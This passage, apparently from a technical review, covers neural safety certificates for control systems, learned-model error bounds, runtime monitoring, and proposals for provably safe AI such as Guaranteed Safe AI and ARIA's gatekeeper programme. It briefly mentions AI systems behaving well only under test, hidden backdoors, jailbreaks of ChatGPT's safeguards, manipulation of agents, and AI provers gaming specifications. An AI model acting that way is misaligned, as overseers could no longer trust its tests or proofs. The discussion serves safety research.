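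A recurrent network can much more than double the number of state variables, because it carries a list of numbers from one step to the next and each number adds a state variable. If the list has 64 numbers, a pendulum with two state variables becomes a system with 66. The 64 added variables have no physical meaning that could help an engineer guess a certificate or decide which values can occur together.

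## What does a certificate prove when the model or the sensing was learned from data?

A proof about a learned model implies nothing about the real system unless we have bounded the error between the two. If that bound is small enough relative to the certificate's margin, the certificate also holds for the real system. For the pendulum, we can calculate how small the bound has to be.

Suppose engineers fitted the linear model $\dot x_1=x_2$, $\dot x_2=-x_1-x_2$ to measurements. The real pendulum moves at this rate plus an error $d$, whose length never exceeds $e$. The error may vary with the state, with time, or with something the model leaves out, such as temperature. For $V=x_1^2+x_1x_2+x_2^2$, the rate of change becomes

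$$\dot V=-V+\nabla V\cdot d\;\le\;-V+e\sqrt{6V}.$$

The last step holds because $6V-\|\nabla V\|^2=(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is never negative. So $V$ still falls wherever it exceeds $6e^2$.

With $e=0.1$, this proves only that the pendulum settles within $V\le0.06$, a region that extends up to 0.35 from rest. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a constant error of this size can move the resting point itself by up to 0.16. The barrier $V-2$ tolerates much larger errors, because it only needs $V$ to fall where $V=2$, which holds for any $e$ below 0.577. The error bound also has to hold only on the edge of the ellipse. Raising the barrier's level to just under 3 still excludes every angle of 2 radians or more, and it increases the tolerated error to about 0.7.

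As with a retrained controller, the certificate still proves convergence to rest if the learned model's error shrinks near the equilibrium, in this case if it never exceeds 28% of the distance from rest. But this requires the model's equilibrium to be in exactly the right place, which is rarely true of a model fitted to noisy measurements.

### Approximating equations that are already known

The strongest error bounds come from comparing the learned model with known equations. This is less pointless than it sounds, because a ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces and can be easier to analyse than equations full of sines and exponentials. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, train a network $N$ to imitate the true motion $f$ and then prove that

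$$\|f(x)-N(x)\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{at every state } x \text{ in a bounded region},$$

where the norm is the largest error in any component. Every trajectory of the true system in that region is then also a trajectory of the network plus some disturbance of at most $\epsilon$. A certificate that tolerates all such disturbances therefore holds for the true system.

Their checker divides the region into boxes. In each box it replaces $f$ by its first-order Taylor expansion at the centre, plus a guaranteed range for the remainder. Marabou, the verifier that Zhou and colleagues used for their platoons, then searches the box for a state where the network could be off by $\epsilon$ or more. If it finds one, the checker evaluates the true equations there. If the error is in fact $\epsilon$ or more, the state is a counterexample. Otherwise the remainder range was too wide, so the checker splits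 the box and tries again. The checker handles each component of the motion separately, so a component with linear equations needs few splits.

Using three-layer networks with 64 neurons per layer, this method certified all ten test systems in at most 95 seconds each. dReal timed out after an hour on eight of them. The largest system, a spacecraft with a weak engine, has five state variables and two controls.

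The proven error bound was 0.012 per component for a model of a jet engine and 0.25 for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with a limit cycle. If both components of the pendulum model had errors of 0.012, the pendulum would still come within about 0.06 of rest. With errors of 0.25, the barrier would still hold, but the pendulum might settle as far as 1.2 from rest, outside the disc where it started.

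Another experiment by Mathiesen and colleagues shows why a low average error cannot replace a bound. They trained a network to predict 50 future states of a two-variable system from its starting state. The mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. The checker tested whether the error ever exceeded 0.1. It certified 99.03% of the region but found 29 violations, all from two starting states near a corner. They note that training data often underrepresent corners. An engineer could still use this network by keeping the system within the certified part of the region.

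The method needs either the equations or guaranteed linear bounds on them. In a further test, the reference was itself a learned model, a network with 4.2 million parameters trained on simulated trajectories of the chaotic Lorenz system. The checker took 89 hours to compare it with a network 98.4% smaller, using a tolerance of 0.6. A bound of this kind lets a proof about the small network apply to the large one, but it does not bound the difference between the large network and the Lorenz equations.

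### Measuring an unknown system densely

If nobody knows the equations, engineers can measure how the real system moves at many states and compare the measurements with the model's predictions. To cover the states in between, they also need a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the model's error can change from one state to another.

Suppose the largest measured error is 0.02, and the error changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If every state lies within 0.04 of a measurement, the error is at most $0.02+2\times0.04=0.1$ everywhere. For a pendulum whose angle and velocity lie between $-2$ and 2, a grid of 5,041 measurements is enough. With six variables over the same range, a grid that keeps every state within 0.04 of a measurement needs about 3.5 trillion.

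The Lipschitz constant has to come from knowledge of the physics. Measurements can only show that it is at least a certain size, because there may always be a steeper change between two measured states. Some systems have no such constant. For example, a robot's foot changes velocity almost instantly when it strikes the ground.

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, tested an earlier method that combines sampled steps with Lipschitz constants. For a motor with two state variables, the method needed 257,149 samples to show with 99% confidence that every trajectory is safe. For a system with four variables, even $10^{19}$ samples would have guaranteed a confidence of only $10^{-30}$. Special structure can sometimes replace dense sampling. For the monotone systems that Alavi and colleagues study, a few simulator queries cover whole boxes of states.

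The platoon certificates of Zhou and colleagues, published in 2026, depend on a measured error too. They train networks to imitate the dynamics and verify the certificate on these networks in steps of length $T$. To carry the result over to the true system, they require the Lyapunov inequality to hold with a margin of

$$\tfrac12\,T\,(L_VL_x+L_{\dot V})\,M_x+L_V\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The first term covers the error from using discrete time steps instead of continuous time. It depends on the system's top speed $M_x$ and on Lipschitz constants for the motion, the certificate and the certificate's rate of change. The second term covers the error of the learned model, where $L_V$ is the steepest slope of $V$ and $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest model error. This term has the same form as $\nabla V\cdot d$ for the pendulum.

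However, $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest error at the points of a grid, and the margin does not allow for larger errors between them. It needs to, because the theorem's inequalities are supposed to hold throughout the operating region. A Lipschitz constant for the error could be used to bound the error between grid points, but the margin would then be larger. Zhou and colleagues also derive some of their constants from the analytic equations, which they know because they simulate the vehicles. For real vehicles, these constants would have to be obtained another way.

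### Bounding the failure rate instead

Engineers can avoid both equations and Lipschitz constants if they accept a weaker claim. Suppose they fix a certificate, then draw 3,000 starting states independently from some distribution, run the real system from each, and find that no trajectory violates the certificate's conditions. If the true violation rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above 0.1%. So they can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

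The calculation doesn't involve the number of state variables or the size of the network. One violation among the 3,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The engineers would need about three million clean runs to bound the rate at one in a million.

The certificate must be fixed before the runs that test it. Training adjusts a certificate until it fits the training trajectories, so a good fit on those trajectories is weak evidence about new ones. One remedy is to set aside separate trajectories for the test. Rickard and colleagues instead use the same trajectories for training and for the guarantee, and correct the bound for the reuse.

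Their method covers reaching a goal, avoiding an unsafe set, and doing both, within a fixed number of steps $T$. For safety, the certificate has the usual signs on the starting set $X_I$ and the unsafe set $X_U$. Along each trajectory it must also satisfy

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)<\frac1T\Big(\inf_{X_U}V-\sup_{X_I}V\Big).$$

$V$ may therefore rise a little at each step, as long as $T$ steps cannot raise it from its highest value on the starting set to its lowest value on the unsafe set.

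The correction to the bound depends on how many trajectories influenced the result. During training, the program keeps a short list of trajectories and adjusts the network to fix the worst violation on the list. It adds another trajectory only if that trajectory has a worse violation and fixing it would require a conflicting change to the network. Training on the final list alone would produce the same certificate, so the list is called a *compression set*. If violations remain, the program sets the listed trajectories aside and trains again on the others. The trajectories set aside still count towards the size of the compression set.

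If a few trajectories out of a thousand determined the certificate, a new one is unlikely to change it. And if a new trajectory violated the certificate, training with that trajectory included would have changed it. For $N$ trajectories and a compression set of size $k<N$, the violation rate is at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ solves

$$\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{m=k}^{N-1}\frac{\binom mk}{\binom Nk}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-N}+\frac{\beta}{6N}\sum_{m=N+1}^{4N}\frac{\binom mk}{\binom Nk}(1-\varepsilon)^{m-N}=1.$$

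For $N=1{,}000$ and $\beta=10^{-5}$, the values in their experiments, the bound is about 1.8% if one trajectory mattered and 3.6% if ten did.

The table compares this bound with the one from testing the property directly on the same trajectories, without a certificate. The results are averages over five repetitions.

| Task | Bound with certificate | Bound from direct test | Time with certificate | Time for direct test |
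|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 2 variables | 2.6% | 1.1% | 4.4 hours | 2.5 s |
| Stay safe, 2 variables | 4.4% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours | 6.0 s |
| Reach a goal safely, 2 variables | 3.5% | 1.1% | 4.1 hours | 6.0 s |
| Stay safe, 8 variables | 1.9% | 1.1% | 0.28 s | 2.3 s |
| Stay safe, 2 variables, system partly unsafe | 38.7% | 3.8% | 9.0 hours | 4.4 s |

The eight-variable problem was the quickest, which supports the claim that the bound does not worsen with dimension. But the problem is also easy, because the unsafe set is a small corner of the state space, far from the starting set. Rickard and colleagues themselves suggest that the two sets are easy to separate.

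In the last row, about 1.3% of new trajectories entered the unsafe set. Such a system cannot have a barrier certificate in the usual sense, but the statistical method still gives a valid bound. That bound is about 30 times the observed rate because the program had to set aside many trajectories before the rest fitted.

The direct test gave a tighter bound in every row, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know how often the system fails. Rickard and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but argue that a certificate is useful in itself and could later help to design controllers, which they have not yet done. A certificate can also serve as a warning signal while the system runs.

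The theorem requires $V$ to have the correct sign everywhere on the starting and unsafe sets, but the program tests the signs only at a dense set of points. If a sign is wrong between those points, the certificate is invalid for every trajectory. These conditions depend only on $V$ and the sets, not on the unknown dynamics, so an SMT solver or bound propagation could check them exactly.

### A low failure rate is not a proof for all states

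Vertovec and colleagues verify a barrier over every state in the region, so the result has no failure rate, but they assume the equations are correct. The statistical method doesn't need that assumption. Its claim depends on how the engineers chose the starting states, though, and applies only to runs of the length they tested.

A failure rate of 0.1% may also mean that the system always fails from one small region. If starting states are drawn uniformly from the unit disc, that region could be a circular patch with a radius of about 0.03. In about 5% of tests with 3,000 runs, no run would start in the patch. For a patch half as wide, this would happen almost half the time. Such a patch may be acceptable for a machine that starts at random, but not for one that an attacker can steer into it or whose daily routine happens to begin there.

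The amounts of data and computing time are hard to compare because the methods prove different claims. On the two-variable motor, Rickard and colleagues needed 1,000 trajectories and 0.9 seconds, against 257,149 samples and 12 minutes for the Lipschitz method. But their result allows a failure rate of 1%, while the Lipschitz method allows none. Each of their samples is also a whole trajectory, whereas a sample in the Lipschitz method is a single step.

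### When the controller sees through a camera

All these methods assume that the controller receives the state. A controller with a camera instead receives an image, which depends on the light, the weather and the road markings as well as on the state. To prove anything about the closed loop, engineers must specify which images can occur at each state, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images a system might encounter.

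Allowing every possible image doesn't work either. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about $10^{308}$ forms. Nearly all are noise, and some show the wrong scene. If any image could occur at any state, the camera would provide no information about the state, and a proof would succeed only for a controller that doesn't need the camera.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use as their test case a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. A camera on its wing feeds a network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. For verification, they replace the camera with a neural network that generates images.

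They trained a generator on 10,000 flight simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway so that it could produce similar ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's state and two numbers for other variation in the images, such as which part of a dashed line is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. This network can be checked in the same kind of way as a controller that receives the state directly.

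Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. An aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway stays on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The method computes reachable sets rather than searching for a certificate function, but a certificate would need the same specification of the images.

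The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To test how well these represent the camera's images, Katz and colleagues found the closest generated image to each training image. The generator they chose closely matched most training images, while another version missed large parts of the centre line. Even the chosen generator did not reproduce the training images exactly, and the proof does not account for the difference. The test also uses images from the same stretch of runway and the same simulator. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day for future work.

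The specification also depends on the engineers' judgement. In an initial check, they found that the generator often produced images with artefacts when its extra inputs were near their limits, so they narrowed the range of those inputs from $[-1,1]$ to $[-0.8,0.8]$. This was reasonable because a real camera would not produce the artefacts, but nobody has a definition of a plausible image to check such decisions against.

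### Bounding the sensing error

Engineers can bound the error in what the network infers from the images instead of describing the images. Under such a bound, called a *perception contract*, the estimate differs from the true state by at most a stated amount whenever the system is in a certain region. The certificate then has to hold for every error within that bound.

For example, suppose a camera estimates the pendulum's velocity with an error of at most $s$, and the controller applies a torque equal to minus the estimate. The torque is then wrong by at most $s$, so the earlier calculation for rounding errors applies. The barrier at $V=2$ holds for any error below about 0.7. With errors of up to 0.1, the pendulum is guaranteed to settle only within $V\le0.04$.

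This splits the problem into two parts that different people can work on. The control engineer proves that the closed loop tolerates the error, which is ordinary certificate synthesis. The vision engineer has to show that the error stays within the contract. There is still no formula for the images, so the evidence for this second part usually comes from tests.

Those tests have to account for the dependence between images. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second collects 3,000 in under two minutes, but if the sun is low, it affects all of them. The images are then not independent samples, so the calculation behind the 0.1% bound does not apply. Independent runs under different conditions would be better evidence. The contract may also need to be wider in some regions, such as those where glare is common, and the certificate can use it if its margin is large enough there.

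### When conditions change after deployment

An error bound or failure rate describes the system at the time of the measurements. The system, or how people use it, may change later.

Using the system differently changes how often each starting state occurs. If no set of starting states becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. This calculation doesn't apply if the system starts in places that the tests never covered, because the increase in likelihood then has no limit. A proof for every state in the starting set doesn't depend on these frequencies.

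Suppose wear halves the pendulum's damping, so that $\dot x_2=-x_1-0.5x_2$. The model error is then $0.5x_2$, which reaches 0.82 on the edge of the ellipse $V=2$ and exceeds the tolerated 0.577. A direct calculation confirms that the old certificate fails, because $V$ now rises at the state $(-0.2,\,1.5)$, close to the edge.

Yet the pendulum is still safe, because its energy never rises. As with the undamped pendulum, $x_1^2+x_2^2-2$ is a valid barrier under Prajna's alternative condition. A violated certificate therefore means that the old proof no longer applies, not that the system will reach an unsafe state.

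### Monitoring and repair

A certificate's conditions apply at each state, so a computer can test them along the trajectory the system actually follows. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses these tests to improve neural controllers and certificates when the dynamics are unknown. The method requires only a way to run the system and observe its states.

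Their simpler monitor raises a warning when the system enters the unsafe set or violates a condition of the certificate. It estimates the Lie derivative from two successive observations:

$$\dot B(x_n)\approx\frac{B(x_{n+1})-B(x_n)}{t_{n+1}-t_n}.$$

This makes it possible to monitor stability as well as safety. No finite observation can show that a system will fail to converge, but a monitor can immediately detect a rise in the Lyapunov function.

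Yu and colleagues point out that shorter intervals make the estimated rate of change of $B$ more accurate. But they can make it less accurate when the sensors are noisy. If each value of $B$ is off by up to 0.01, the estimated rate can be off by 0.2 with an interval of 0.1 seconds, and by 2 with an interval of 0.01 seconds.

A second monitor, for safety only, tries to warn earlier. It estimates how soon the system could reach the unsafe set or a state that violates the certificate, given a limit on the system's acceleration, and warns according to thresholds the user sets.

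The repair step adds the states that triggered warnings to the training data and retrains both networks, or only the certificate if the controller must not change. The main experiment used a simulated delivery drone with eight state variables, flying among 1,024 other drones on fixed routes. Yu and colleagues monitored 1,000 runs, retrained the networks, and measured the results on 50 further runs. They use the convention $B\ge0$ on safe states. The "rate condition" in the table requires $\dot B\ge-B$.

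| Source of new training data | Violations found | Time in safe states | Time with $B\ge0$ | Time with rate condition satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original networks) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Unsafe states and certificate violations | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Predictive monitor, fewest warnings | 146 | 99.06% | 100% | 90.11% |
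| Predictive monitor, most warnings | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

Monitoring the certificate gave better results than collecting unsafe states alone, even in the two cases where it supplied fewer new examples. This is probably because the certificate can be violated in states where the controller can still avoid a collision. The certificate helped find these states even though its rate condition originally held less than half the time.

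After repair, the rate condition still fails about 8% to 10% of the time, so the repaired function is not a valid certificate. The system is in safe states 99.13% of the time, which leaves about one second of each 120-second run in unsafe ones. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee correctness and that a repair could make a controller worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

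In a second test, a ship with six state variables moved among 32 others. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, but its barrier function often violated the conditions. Retraining only the barrier function, in two rounds with 15,000 and then 20,000 more monitored runs, greatly reduced the violations. This made the function a better description of the controller's behaviour without making the controller safer.

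Yu and colleagues' experiments use monitoring to collect training data in simulation, and they leave the use of the predictive monitor on deployed systems for future work. Their evidence that it gives early warnings consists of example runs in which the estimated time to a certificate violation reached zero before the estimated time to an unsafe state.

On a deployed machine, a warning helps only if something can respond to it. A backup controller could take over, as on the F-16, but it needs its own proof and enough time to act. An engineer can also monitor the assumptions behind a proof. For the pendulum, a computer could compare the observed motion with the model and raise a warning when the difference approaches 0.577. The barrier requires this bound only on the edge of the ellipse, so a warning well inside the ellipse would leave time to stop the motor or switch to a backup. The monitor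 would still not detect errors in places the pendulum has not yet visited.

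## Could certificates cover general-purpose AI systems?

Every certified system described so far has a definite list of state variables, a rule for how they change, and an unsafe set that an engineer can write as an inequality. It is much less clear what these would be for a general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that answers questions, writes software and operates other programs. Some researchers still want mathematical guarantees for such systems, and their plans include certificates.

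### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to show that their systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already do, and that tests alone can't provide this evidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system could also behave well only when it detects a test, or contain a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger.

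Their alternative has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

Certificate synthesis already has this structure, with a dynamical model as the world model and an unsafe set as the specification. A barrier certificate proves that a violation is impossible in the model, and a supermartingale certificate bounds its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). A soundly checked certificate of either kind reaches level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability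 of failure. Alessandro Abate, one of the co-authors, also helped develop Fossil and LLM2Cert.

The verifier may check what the AI produces instead of the AI. If an AI designs a controller for a power grid and supplies a certificate with it, engineers can check the certificate against their model of the grid without understanding the AI. LLM2Cert can use an unreliable language model to propose certificates for the same reason.

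Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to account for errors in the world model too. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ in the real world. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this bound is about 37%. An agent that acts once a second for a year takes about 31.5 million steps, so a confidence of 99% requires $\epsilon$ to be below about one in three billion. It is hard to see what evidence could establish an error rate that low for a world model that includes people.

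### The ARIA programme

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is spending £59 million on a programme that grew out of these ideas. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the 2024 proposal's lead author. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's safety.

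ARIA has since changed course. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications closed because AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon arrive anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for applications in physical systems. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA says the pace of progress has disproved the programme's assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds the political reason that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely".

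Ammann expects the programme to end in 2027. As of late 2026, it has two parts. One builds open-source tools that help AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. The other applies these tools, starting with cybersecurity, where ARIA has funded eight projects with £22 million. Another call for proposals is open on a rolling basis. ARIA requires the cybersecurity teams to state their threat models and assumptions, and to provide machine-checked proofs of key security properties. A separate team then attacks each verified system.

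Certificates still have a role. Ammann includes barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the kinds of evidence the tools should support. She considers neural certificates promising for systems such as a power grid with a neural controller, where a proof by formula may be impractical. ARIA also funds two theory projects, one on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic and one, led by Abate, on formal certification of AI agents.

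Most of this work uses AI to prove things about software, hardware and control systems. The programme's main goal is no longer to prove that a general-purpose AI is safe, although some of the funded work is about containing AI agents. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part before choosing a team to carry it out, so the change is weak evidence about whether a gatekeeper could work.

### Can a model include people and the open world?

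Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. In his example, engineers used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance rover's Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. The same gap appeared in the F-16 tests, where the real aircraft exceeded a load limit that the model stayed within.

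Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, replied that Dickson's standard was too strict. He points out that the proposal asks for a quantified level of risk and doesn't require a failure rate of zero, which answers the charge that it promises certainty. But a bound calculated in a model applies to the real world only if someone has also bounded the model's error, as is also true of learned models of physical systems.

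Dickson also thinks the most serious threats are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier then has to prove safety for every behaviour in the set. Engineers treat unknown disturbances the same way.

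This reply works well for physical safety. The braking car from the section on controllers needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s can come at most 8 metres closer in that time, so the car is safe if it starts braking 48 metres away. The calculation doesn't depend on why the pedestrian walks or in which direction.

This approach works much less well for a chatbot. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, any message could lead a reader to do harm, so only a chatbot that never sends messages would count as safe. A smaller set of reactions would need a justification from psychology. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a co-author of the proposal, a critic asks how anyone would construct such a set. Engineers who verify camera-based controllers have a similar problem when they decide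 which images the model should allow.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires accurate predictions of the world. They conclude that if such a system exists, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. However, the system's predictions may be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can read or check. A safety proof also has to cover every course of events that the specification concerns, whereas a plan needs only one to be predictable, and the planner can correct mistakes along the way.

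Even a perfect model needs data about the starting state. Dickson describes a project at Google that mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells. A certificate doesn't require an exact measurement of the starting state, only a set of states that contains it, such as the pendulum's unit disc. But the more an engineer leaves unmeasured, the larger that set becomes and the harder the property is to prove.

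### Can anyone write down what counts as harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would be difficult to formalise. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. A measurable substitute, such as a count of complaints, may track harm well until someone optimises a system to score well on it. Dickson adds the example of misinformation, since an authentic photograph can mislead out of context.

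The problem exists even when everything involved is software. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown bug. We can prove that a program does what its author intended, but to prove that it breaks nothing elsewhere, we would need a specification that covers every system it might reach.

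Supporters reply that many useful specifications are much narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI hardware that works only in a permitted location, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Verifying such a synthesiser doesn't require simulating the human body. If the specification lists the forbidden sequences, the proof only has to show that the machine refuses to make them, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

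Steve Omohundro, another author of the 2024 proposal, argues in the same discussion that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't need a method that can verify arbitrary systems. He aims to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, a more modest goal than proving that the AI itself behaves safely. Another commenter objects that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

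Narrow specifications are a convincing answer for narrow tasks, but relying on them limits the original claim to those tasks. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes AI tools that help produce verified software but doesn't consider them a substitute for work on AI safety. He also expects a plan to build such tools instead of generally capable AI to be uncompetitive. How much this matters depends on what share of valuable work can be formally specified, and nobody in this debate offers a good estimate.

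Young makes the stronger claim in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. That result alone doesn't rule out useful proofs, since checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete and engineers still verify particular networks. The difficulty of describing an ambiguous world in a formal language is a more serious obstacle, because a faster solver wouldn't remove it.

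### What a language-model agent would need

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads the text so far and writes the next action, such as a command or a web request. The program carries out each action and adds the result to the text. The table shows how the requirements of a certificate apply to three versions of the problem.

| Requirement | Language model alone | Agent on the open internet | Agent's payments, through a gate |
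|---|---|---|---|
| State | The text so far | The text and everything the agent can affect | The remaining budget |
| Transition rule | Known exactly | Unknown outside the program | Subtract each approved payment |
| Unsafe set | Harmful text, with no agreed formula | Harmful outcomes, with no agreed formula | Total payments above the budget |
| Feasible check? | Not at this size with current methods | No | Yes |

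A developer who has the model's weights knows the transition rule in the first column exactly, apart from rounding, because the weights determine the probability of each next *token* (a word or part of a word). Supermartingale certificates are also suited to the random choice of tokens. The obstacle is size. With 100,000 possible tokens and room for 100,000 of them, there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ possible texts. Large language models have billions of parameters, while the largest network that Vertovec and colleagues verified had 512 hidden neurons. Each layer of a transformer also multiplies many uncertain quantities together, which makes bounds loose.

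Even a stronger checker would not be enough, because the property may be false. If some prompt can make a model write instructions for a weapon, no valid certificate can prove that it never does. Users easily got around ChatGPT's safeguards, which suggests that such prompts are common.

For an agent on the internet, the state also includes websites, other computers and the people who read its messages. We could safely assume that any reply might come back from outside, but this includes replies written to manipulate the agent, so the proof would have to show that no text can manipulate it.

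The approach in the third column avoids these problems by proving much less. Suppose an agent starts with a budget of £100, and a small program, the gate, must approve every payment. If $b$ is the remaining budget, the gate approves a payment $a$ only if $0\le a\le b$, and the budget then becomes $b-a$. The function $B=-b$ is a barrier certificate. It starts at $-100$, it is positive only if the agent has overspent, and an approved payment cannot make it positive because $a\le b$.

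The proof doesn't depend on the language model, so it remains valid if the developer retrains or replaces the model. But it assumes that the agent has no other way to pay. It also doesn't rule out the agent buying something dangerous for £5 or persuading a person to spend their own money.

### Barrier functions for text

Several groups have tried to apply barrier functions to the text itself. They start with a classifier, a neural network that scores how toxic a text is, for example from 0 to 1. If scores above 0.5 count as unsafe, $h=0.5-\text{score}$ can serve as the barrier function, and a text counts as safe when $h\ge0$. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) describes a filter that removes undesirable words during generation so that the text stays within such a limit.

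If a simple filter of this kind allows only tokens that keep the score at or below 0.5, it is easy to prove that the score never exceeds 0.5. The filter always needs an allowed action, and it can end the text when every possible next token would break the limit.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, designed a filter that also keeps a set distance from the threshold. They treat a transformer's computation as continuous-time motion steered by a control input. As in the car's safety filter, an input is allowed if it satisfies a linear inequality. They prove that if generation starts with enough clearance, it never violates the margin, and that the prescribed clearance recovers exponentially. The proof assumes, roughly, that the control can move the internal state as needed and that the classifier's score responds. In simulations on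 a small transformer, the filter increased the distance from the threshold.

The theorem is about the classifier's score, so if the classifier gives a coded insult a score of 0.2, the filter lets it through and the theorem still holds. A margin of 0.1 protects readers only if the classifier's error never exceeds 0.1, and people who want toxic output will look for wording that causes a larger error. The theorem also concerns a continuous-time model, whereas a real transformer computes in layers and adds whole tokens. These discrete steps can jump over a barrier, so applying the guarantee to a real model requires a further argument.

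*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers to steer language models. A learned barrier is only a score that worked on the tested examples until someone verifies the barrier conditions at all the relevant states. Even a fully verified barrier could fail to prevent harm if its definition of harm were wrong or incomplete.

### What changes when proofs become cheap?

Verified software can withstand determined attackers. Ammann cites a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, held up under sustained attack on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was the expert work required, which grew quickly with system size. Language models can now do part of this work, as LLM2Cert's Lean proofs show. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether such tools could help secure critical software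 in an effort as large as the preparations for the year 2000 bug.

In the ARIA interview, Dalrymple also argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. Omohundro likewise wants untrusted AI systems to supply designs together with proofs that trusted programs can check with little computation.

Making proofs easy to find doesn't make it equally easy to choose the right statement to prove. Ammann observes that as proof search scales up, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine these carefully. The flawed barrier condition of 2004 is a small example of what can go wrong with them.

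Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help write specifications by proposing them, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates disagree. This could expose many mistakes before anyone relies on a proof. But a proof checker can't confirm that a formula expresses what people want, so someone still has to judge which candidate is right in those cases. Leaving that judgement to the AI that writes the proofs would be risky, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards specifications that are easy to satisfy.

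The proof for the payment gate takes one line. Most of the work would be finding every way the agent could spend money and making sure each one goes through the gate.
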